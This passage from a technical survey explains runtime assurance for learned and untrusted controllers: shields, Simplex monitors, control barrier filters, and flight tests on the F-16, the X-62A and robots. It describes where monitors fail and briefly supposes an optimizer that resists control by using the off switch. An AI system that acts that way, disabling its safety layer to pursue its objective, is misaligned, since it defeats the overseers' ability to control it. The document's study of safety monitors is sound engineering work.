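*ProSh* (2025) extends the risk budget to agents that have no model, and limits the expected harm only approximately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate the probability that the agent can complete a whole sequence of actions safely. In a simulated city, training with this shield was considerably safer than training with one that looked only a step or so ahead, and performance on the task was equal. Because part of the safety layer is now learned, the safety of such a method depends on how accurate the learned estimate is.

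### When the shield cannot see the whole state

A shield may also have incomplete information about the current state, since the sensors in a partially observable Markov decision process reveal only part of it. Finding good policies for such processes is hard, and no algorithm can solve some versions of the problem, but a shield doesn't need the best policy. It can track all the states the system might be in and allow only actions that are safe in every one of them. On the robot's original track, the shield allows the robot to stay or move left in cell 2, but only to move left in cell 3. If the sensors can't distinguish the two cells, the shield must allow only the move left in both. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples, with guaranteed safety and, in some cases, faster learning.

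This guarantee assumes that the model correctly describes what the sensors can show in each state. Even when the state is fully visible, someone has to write a function that translates sensor readings into states of the shield's model. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, users who use their own environment supply this function as ordinary code. The proof starts from the translated state, so if a vision system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the shield checks the car's action against a state with no pedestrian.

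## The Simplex architecture and safety filters

Computing a shield usually means listing every state and working out which actions are safe in each. The position and speed of a car or an aircraft vary continuously, so the list would be infinite, and even a coarse version can be too large to compute. With the Simplex architecture, engineers instead build one simple controller that they can prove safe, then let the optimizer run for as long as that controller could still take over in time.

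The Simplex design dates from the 1990s and was first meant for updating software. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change a machine's control software safely while the machine is running. Lui Sha, one of its developers, stated the general principle in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

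Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow method, bubble sort, is correct, but cannot prove the same of a much faster one. They can still use the fast method if they put a small verified program around it. That program lets the fast method reorder the items but not add, delete or change any, then reads through the result once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast method runs past its time limit, the program uses bubble sort instead, so the output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast method.

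Engineers often can't check a machine's controller in this way, because they have no test for whether a single steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command. The monitor rejects commands that might make recovery impossible and allows all others, whether or not they are correct. The optimizer can again be a person, such as a patient who can press a button for more morphine after major surgery. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

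### The switching rule

A Simplex system has an optimizer, a verified fallback and a monitor, which the Simplex literature calls the decision module. The monitor's test depends on the fallback's recoverable set. Let β(s) be the action that the fallback takes in state s, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states with two properties:

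- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too.

The monitor accepts a proposed action a only if f(s, a) is in R, which means that the fallback can still keep the system safe after one more control period under the optimizer. If the action has several possible outcomes, all of them must lie in R. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback takes over.

The guarantee follows by the same induction as for shields, since the monitor accepts only actions that lead back into R, and the fallback's actions lead there by definition. But a shield with an absolute guarantee allows an action if some strategy could keep the system safe afterwards, while a Simplex monitor allows it only if one particular fallback could. Simplex therefore blocks some actions that a shield would allow, but engineers need to analyse only one controller.

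For some machines, a formula describes R. Hobbs and colleagues explain that for others, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it safely reaches a "backup set", a small set of states where the system can stay indefinitely. For example, a car can stand still, an aeroplane can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. Simulation works well when the surroundings change, but small errors in the model or sensor readings grow as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

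The proof also has to cover timing. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) automate proofs that the monitor checks often enough and that the system recovers within a bounded time. Sha adds that faults in the optimizer must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the software that switches between them.

### A car approaching a wall

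Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall. Its fallback is full braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The monitor decides every 0.1 seconds, and the car keeps the same acceleration between decisions.

For each proposed action, the monitor adds the distance that the car would cover in the next 0.1 seconds to the distance that it would then need to stop. For speed v, acceleration a, control period T and braking rate b, the gap d to the wall must satisfy

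vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d.

| Action for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered | New speed | Stopping distance from there | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 2.0 m | 19.5 m/s | 38.0 m | 40.0 m |
| Coast | 2.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 42.0 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 2.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 41.2 m | 43.2 m |

Accelerating takes more room than coasting almost entirely because the car then needs a longer distance to stop. If the wall is 43 m away, the monitor allows the car to coast but blocks acceleration. At 50 m it allows all three actions, including acceleration, because full braking a tenth of a second later could still stop the car before the wall. These figures assume that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², which they may not on a wet road.

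### When the optimizer gets control back

If the optimizer proposes to accelerate at 43 m, the fallback brakes. The rule so far does not specify how long the fallback should stay in control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the fallback in control until a release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control to the optimizer as soon as the system is back in a safe region.

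In the original Simplex design, a person had to re-enable the optimizer by hand. This is safe, but a single bad proposal, or a single false alarm from the monitor, ends the journey. The car would brake to a standstill 3 m from the wall and stay there, even if the optimizer had been about to slow down anyway. The fallback then has to be good enough to finish the job, which makes it harder to design.

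Returning control immediately causes a different problem, rapid switching, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the optimizer keeps proposing to accelerate. The monitor makes the car brake for three periods, after which it is slow enough for one period of acceleration to pass the test. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second, and then the monitor makes it brake until it stops, less than 2 cm from the wall. Chattering wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers.

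The usual solution is to make the test for returning control stricter than the test for taking it away. Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe two ways to do this in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The monitor can simulate the optimizer some time ahead and return control only if the optimizer would not trigger another switch. More simply, the monitor can wait until the system is well away from the boundary of the recoverable set. The choice affects performance but not safety, provided the monitor never returns control in a state where it would immediately have to take it back.

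### Retraining the optimizer after a switch

An optimizer that has made a mistake may repeat it as soon as it regains control. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain their optimizer, a neural network, while the fallback controls the machine. The network keeps proposing actions, but the machine doesn't execute them. A simulator calculates what each action would have done, and the learning algorithm heavily penalizes any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

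Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, which had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 training updates while the fallback was in control. They then tested the network without its safety layer from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. The number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Extending the original training by 3 million steps helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on situations that the rover meets. However, the obstacles never moved, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar terrain, and the 8 remaining failures are a reason to keep the monitor.

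The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot take insulin back after an overdose, so the strongest fallback is to switch off the pump. The monitor has to do this well before blood sugar falls too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately used a poorly trained network, which triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

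Another experiment suggests that agents can come to depend on a safety layer. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an upright pole. For some networks, the safety layer replaced each unrecoverable action, and the learning algorithm learned only from the replacement. Tested without the safety layer, these networks proposed an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Other networks received a penalty for their own bad proposals, and all of their 1,000 runs lasted the full 500 steps. For post-shields, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning from the replacement. This gives the agent accurate information about the replacement but no reason to stop proposing the original action, so the optional penalty for risky proposals matters a great deal if the agent may ever have to act without the shield.

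### Checking plans instead of proving the fallback

Proving a fallback safe is easy for a car that only has to brake. For a group of aircraft that must avoid one another it may be impossible, even when engineers have a controller that works well in practice. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for that proof. In their design neither controller is verified, and the monitor checks complete plans:

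1. The optimizer proposes an action.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan that starts with that action and should end in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the previous one and carries out its first action.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next action of the plan it already has.

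For the car at 43 m, the monitor accepts the plan "coast for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stationary". It rejects "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stationary" because the car would stop about 20 cm beyond the wall, and it continues with the stored plan instead.

The system always has a plan that the monitor has already checked, so it stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a correct monitor and an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the monitor never overrides the optimizer if every action of the optimizer is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

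In the first case study, 12 simulated robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. The monitor rejected ten plans, and all the robots arrived. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the required minimum of 1.7. The second case study uses simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards the centre of a circle. The fallback consists of neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for drones, which was designed mainly for two aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft directly, two of them passed 175 feet apart, well under the 500 feet that defines a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the original system caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The 15 aircraft also fell into a pattern resembling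 a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

The monitor also interfered less. Black-Box Simplex let four aircraft fly much straighter courses, keeping them 1,600 feet apart, compared with 5,342 feet under the original system. An optimizer that may go right up to the safety limit can be expected to leave margins this thin. Such margins are harmless in a simulation with an exact model, but real aircraft would need a larger required separation to allow for errors.

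The design's drawback is the computation it requires during operation. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would run at less than four times real time, so it could check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If a check is too slow, the stored plan takes over, which keeps the aircraft safe but takes control away from the optimizer.

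### Several fallbacks and a larger recoverable set

An optimizer has more freedom when the recoverable set is larger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges this set in two ways for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path.

First, they compute separate recoverable sets for different curvatures of the path. Without information about the next bend, the monitor has to use only the states that are recoverable for every curvature. When it has information that a gentle left-hand bend is coming, it can use the larger set for such bends. The computation takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop, but it happens before the robot sets off.

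Second, they provide two fallbacks. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of positions; the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and recovers sooner, but from fewer positions. The monitor accepts an action if either fallback could recover from the resulting position. After a switch, the slower fallback can begin the recovery and pass control to the faster one. Control returns to the optimizer once the robot is inside a smaller core region around the path.

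In an idealized simulation with 1,000 runs per configuration, Jäger and colleagues reversed the optimizer's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path. With both fallbacks available, the monitor switched when the robot was 0.44 m off the path on average, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the single fallbacks. The second fallback therefore gave the optimizer slightly more freedom.

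The tests on the physical robot matter more. Checking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in the idealized simulation, as the theory predicts, but on the real robot it failed in every configuration, with deviations of up to 11 m. The model had left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Jäger and colleagues compensated by having the monitor predict the effect of the optimizer's action further ahead, which makes it intervene earlier. Ten periods were enough in a more realistic simulation but still allowed three violations on the robot, all with the two-fallback design. Keeping every configuration within the limit took 15 periods. They found that figure by trial, so no proof covers it.

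They then set the lookahead to 12 periods and let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period.

### Safety filters

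At 43 m, the Simplex monitor replaces a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² with full braking, although coasting would have been safe. A safety filter instead changes the proposed action only as much as is needed for safety. Most filters rely on a control barrier function h(x), which measures the remaining safety margin in state x. The function is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

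To keep the system inside, the margin must not be shrinking at the moment it reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues give this boundary condition, known as Nagumo's theorem. A filter that acted only at the boundary would intervene very suddenly, so the control barrier function condition applies everywhere in the safe region:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The system may use up its margin, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. After t seconds the margin is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never falls below zero.

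If the system moves according to dx/dt = F(x, u), where u is the action, the filter finds the actual action u_act by solving a small optimization problem at every step:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over all actions u that the machine can perform, subject to ∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here u_des is the optimizer's proposal, and the left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. If the proposal satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearest action that does.

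For the car, a natural barrier function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after full braking. The gap shrinks at rate v, so dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The filter applies this limit or the optimizer's proposal, whichever is lower. The table shows the acceleration the car receives at 20 m/s when the optimizer proposes 3 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

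| Gap to wall | Margin h | Simplex | Filter, α = 1 per second | Filter, α = 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 m | 10 m | 3 | −2.5 | 3 |
| 43 m | 3 m | −5 | −4.25 | 2.5 |
| 42 m | 2 m | −5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

The condition assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the car held the 2.5 m/s² from the table for a full 0.1 seconds, it would need 43.02 m, which is 2 cm more than it has. A version for controllers that act in steps requires the margin at the end of each period to be at least a chosen fraction of its current value. If that fraction is zero, the test matches the Simplex test for this car, and the highest acceleration it permits at 43 m is 2.45 m/s². The two designs then differ only in how they handle a proposal that fails.

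### Switching compared with filtering

A filter can in principle allow more than Simplex. It searches over all the machine's actions, so it can use any region that some choice of actions can keep safe, whereas Simplex is limited to states from which its one fallback can recover. For the car, the two regions are identical because no action is safer than full braking. They would differ if the car could also steer around the wall but the fallback only braked. In practice, engineers often cannot find a barrier function for the largest region and use a smaller one.

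A filter may also interfere for longer. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue for delaying the fallback and then switching to it completely. They construct a tube of states around the fallback's planned path. From any state in the tube, the fallback provably returns the system to that path, with the distance shrinking at a rate of at least γ. If the tube has radius r, the fallback can keep the system inside as long as disturbances push it outwards no faster than γr. The optimizer controls the system without correction while the system is in the tube, and the monitor can schedule the switch for any moment before the system would leave.

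Berrueta and colleagues compared switching with filtering in 20 simulated flights of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, past an obstacle of uncertain size. The optimizer followed a fast route planned for an obstacle much smaller than the real one, and the fallback followed a cautious route. A filter built from the same two controllers reached the goal every time, in 6.7 seconds on average. Switching also succeeded every time and took 5.2 seconds, but its minimum clearance from the obstacle was 0.15 m, compared with 0.23 m for the filter. A plain barrier-function filter crashed in all 20 flights, but only because it had been given the optimizer's mistaken obstacle size. The crashes show how much a filter depends on a correct safe region, but they are not evidence against filtering itself.

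The comparison covers only one task. The method switches once and the fallback flies the rest of the route, so the method favours switching where the fallback can finish the job well. The wind gusts were stronger than the proof allows for, so the perfect record is partly an experimental result. Berrueta and colleagues have since used the method on a full-scale racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limits of its grip.

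Researchers disagree about which design chatters. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switching and present filters as a smoother alternative, while Jäger and colleagues consider it a weakness of filters and a reason to prefer Simplex. Both can be right. A switch jumps between two very different actions, and without a strict rule for returning control it can do so repeatedly. A filter's output changes gradually if its measurements do, but noise near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. For the car at 20 m/s, an error of 1 m in the measured gap changes the filter's limit by 2.5 m/s² with α = 10, but by only 0.25 m/s² with α = 1. Lowering α can therefore make a filter smoother, but it also makes the filter intervene earlier.

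Some engineers try to avoid the jump by blending the two controllers, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. Jäger and colleagues point out that the blend is hard to verify. If one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, averaging their commands may steer straight toward it.

A Simplex monitor with a precomputed recoverable set only has to look up whether the predicted state belongs to it, while a filter has to solve an optimization problem in every period. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does for the car, this problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Jäger and colleagues warn that for other machines the problem can be much harder, with no firm limit on how long a solution will take. Constraints can also conflict, leaving no allowed action.

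Engineers must therefore prove that in every state with h ≥ 0, some action within the machine's physical limits satisfies the filter's constraint. The car's barrier function meets this requirement because full braking always satisfies the constraint. A simpler choice, h = d, would fail. Its constraint, v ≤ αd, doesn't include acceleration, so a car already going too fast could do nothing to satisfy it at that moment. For Simplex, engineers must prove that the fallback keeps the system safe starting from any state in the recoverable set. Black-Box Simplex replaces that proof with checks during operation, but still needs a verified monitor and an accurate model.

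Like shields, these designs all depend on a correct estimate of the current state. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, pairing a machine-learning system with a safety-oriented one and letting the two cooperate.

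## Runtime assurance in aircraft and robots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a Simplex-type safety layer, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in autumn 2014. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out or become disoriented. The pilot is the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues treat the pilot much as they would treat a neural network, as a source of commands that the safety layer may have to replace.

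### How Auto GCAS decides when to take over

On the F-16, the fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). During flight, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow in this manoeuvre and compares it with the ground ahead, using a digital elevation map and a safety buffer. If the two meet, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

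A fixed minimum height could not replace this prediction, because the height an aircraft needs depends on its speed and the steepness of its dive. The pull-up roughly follows a circular arc of radius v²/(4g), since gravity offsets about one of the five g. From a dive at angle θ, the aircraft loses a height of (v²/4g)(1 − cos θ) before it levels out. That is about 140 m for a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s and about 1,150 m for a 60-degree dive at 300 m/s. The aircraft also loses height during the roll before the pull-up.

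The system must not act too early either, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Its designers measured earliness by the "time available", the number of seconds the system could still wait before its recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from this that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

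Pilots can also choose between two protection levels. The normal setting has buffers that suit most flying. The minimum setting shrinks the buffers for very low flight, which reduces protection.

### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and only third to preventing collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt any recovery. To avoid interfering, it must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off.

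This order makes sense because a safety layer can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision to avoid, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the order was critical to the system's acceptance, and pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training.

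But the ranking also assumes that the pilot is usually competent and wants to survive. If a sensor fails, Auto GCAS can do nothing, and the aircraft is as safe as it would be without the system. If an untrusted optimizer were flying, the aircraft would have no protection once the safety layer stopped acting. An optimizer that gained from flying too low would also have a reason to use the off switch. Auto GCAS therefore demonstrates the prediction and fallback of a Simplex system, but not control over an optimizer that resists.

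### The record of Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

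The warning system had detected the danger and the instructor had recognized it, but neither could move the controls. The aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, and at that rate a delay of 1.5 seconds means losing at least 1,350 feet of altitude.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave a slightly higher count in December 2026, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, so this is a manufacturer's figure.

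The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and more aircraft are due to get it. At the same event in December 2026, the Lockheed Martin executive announced a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit the system to Israel's F-16s. The US Navy will start installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and on the Growler, an electronic warfare aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

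The saves are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering unaided. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and didn't. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that controlled flight into terrain causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, though the 98% figure is an estimate rather than an observed rate.

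### What the standards require

Auto GCAS protects aircraft flown by qualified pilots. Certifying a civil aircraft that relies on a neural network is harder. Hobbs and colleagues explain that certifying commercial aircraft requires evidence that the most serious failures are "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to produce that evidence for a large learned controller by the usual methods.

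ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, offers runtime assurance as a way around this problem. Its standard F3269-21 covers aircraft systems with functions too complex to assure conventionally, and it bases assurance on the parts around those functions. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), by two NASA researchers, recommends requirements for the monitor, the fallback and the complex function in civil aviation.

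Most of the requirements apply to the monitor. Engineers should derive its rules from an analysis of the whole system's hazards, write them precisely and, if possible, express them in formal logic. The monitor has to work in all foreseeable operating conditions, and whatever makes the complex function fail must not also disable the monitor. For example, it must not share a power supply or a faulty sensor with the controller it checks. In the ASTM architecture, the monitor receives only trusted inputs. Brat and Pai allow untrusted inputs in some designs but add a separate "input assurance" function, which checks the data that the monitor and the fallback receive.

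The fallback must, above all, be correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it. It may offer a reduced service, such as landing early. Engineers also have to confirm that the conditions they assumed in designing it match those in which the aircraft will fly. The ASTM standard allows several fallbacks, such as separate ones for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and closed airspace. Hobbs and colleagues warn that two fallbacks may be needed at once and require incompatible manoeuvres, and they describe how best to combine them as an open research question.

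Both documents base the required level of proof on the worst outcome that the safety layer is supposed to prevent. Brat and Pai add that the layer may never have weaker assurance than the system it monitors. Engineers also have to analyse the harm that the monitor itself could cause.

The mathematical guarantee holds even if the complex function is an arbitrary optimizer. Brat and Pai nevertheless state that runtime assurance does not remove the obligation to assure the system it protects. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. This guidance is consistent with the guarantee, which assumes a correct model and correct measurements. If either may be wrong, a controller that seldom needs correcting makes an accident less likely.

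Neither document binds a manufacturer. Brat and Pai call their recommendations preliminary and address them largely to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, as material for future rules. A voluntary standard counts towards certification when a regulator accepts it as a way to show compliance. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports intense debate within the industry over how to assure learned systems at all.

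### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The best-known aircraft to fly under learned controllers is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it to test experimental control systems for more than two decades. In 2022, engineers upgraded it to run machine-learning models but did not change its older protective system.

That system consists of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. In Simplex terms, the automatic fallback only has to fly until the safety pilot takes over, so it needn't be able to finish the mission or land. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described the first moments after a trip as disconcerting, because "things still look like they're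 going bad initially".

The safety pilot is also a layer of protection. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* notes that a safety pilot is always aboard and can disengage the test system, whether or not an automatic limit has tripped. The pilot can respond to a danger that none of the 200 limits covers, but has to notice it in time.

In December 2022, learned agents flew the aircraft in 12 test flights against simulated opponents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could switch from one agent to another in minutes, and could revise an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. An official on one of the two programmes credited this to the design of the safety trips. The original Simplex designers wanted the same advantage when they set out to make software updates safe.

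In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the safety pilots never had to use their switch in these fights. This is evidence that the agents behaved acceptably to the people on board. It doesn't show how often the automatic trips acted or came close to acting, because the pilots' switch is separate from them.

The newest results have the same limitation. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, which the Air Force announced on 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*), so the agent now had to cope with real sensor data. The official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems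 Upgrades*, also describes a parallel programme that tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. It gives no number of automatic interventions or pilot takeovers for either programme, so the 27 intercepts are much better evidence about the agent's ability than about the safety layer.

Other fighter tests in 2026 also kept people in the cockpit. When Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, test pilots were aboard to disengage it, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent had flown one of a group of F-16s that are more ordinary than the X-62A. Each aircraft's pilot monitors the agent in flight and can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

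*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman in formation with another aircraft. An automatic layer would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. To learn how well the layer works by itself, testers have to send it dangerous commands deliberately, because a well-trained network might never issue them. The plan therefore includes separate flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network and issues dangerous commands that the testers have chosen.

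### A pilot who attacks the limits

The most detailed public test of an automatic layer on the X-62A had a human pilot at the controls. In September 2024, a team flew a safety filter called Guardrails on the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test scenarios over five flights. The pilot had orders to try to break the limits.

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

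u_act = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_fallback, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

To find h, the filter simulates the fallback from the current state and takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. With β = 1, the fallback's share λ is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1 and 100% when h is zero.

Jäger and colleagues objected to blending because the average of two sensible commands can be dangerous. Singletary and colleagues can still prove their blend safe because the fallback has full control at the edge of the set of states from which it can recover. A blended command may move the aircraft towards that edge, but the fallback can still recover the aircraft there.

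The fallback is a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the aircraft away from the boundary of the permitted airspace and the altitude limits. At speed V and bank angle φ, the turn has a radius of V²/(g tan φ), and the pilot feels 1/cos φ times normal gravity. At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank gives a radius of about 2.4 km at 2 g, and a 75-degree bank gives about 1.1 km at 3.9 g. A tighter turn would let the filter intervene later, but the tests also limited the load to 4 g.

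In one test, the permitted altitudes ran from 18,700 to 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot flew straight at the edge of the permitted airspace. The filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary, then held it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll across. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits over ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the airspace boundary or the altitude floor.

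The load limits held less well. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded this by a fraction of a g when the pilot pulled hard. The model treated the response to a command as a simple lag, and the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. All 14 scenarios were completed, but the aircraft did not stay within every limit throughout. They suggest a wider margin or a better model of the controls.

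The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude floor when the pilot kept pushing down, because control switched rapidly between pilot and filter. Giving the fallback more authority would have reduced this, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control near the limit. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter had no rule against this, and without one, a filter of this kind will accept commands that waste speed. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the airflow in future versions.

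### Robots

Robots allow harsher tests because a failure seldom kills anyone. Singletary and colleagues developed their filter on quadrotors before they put it on a jet. The drone had to stay inside a virtual box, and the fallback stopped it or, if it was already close to a wall, moved it back inwards. In outdoor flights with a human pilot, the filter stopped a drone travelling at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a vertical boundary.

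The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues strayed up to 11 m from its path until its monitor predicted further ahead. As with the filter on the X-62A, the mathematics was sound, but the engineers had used too simple a model of how the machine responds to commands.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a public testbed that lets remote users run experiments on a swarm of real robots and uses a barrier-function filter to prevent damage. The operators cannot know what a user's program will do, so the filter has to handle a much wider variety of controllers than one research team would think of testing. Most users presumably want their experiments to work, though, and are not trying to damage the robots.

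### When protective automation causes the accident

All these systems can override a controller based on sensor readings. If those readings are wrong, the override can cause an accident, as three airliner flights show.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which had begun sending brief false spikes, including some in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight control computers push the nose down when the angle nears the limit.

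Airbus had foreseen false spikes. When the computers detected one, they ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used an earlier value. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as genuine. They then responded to a stall that was not happening.

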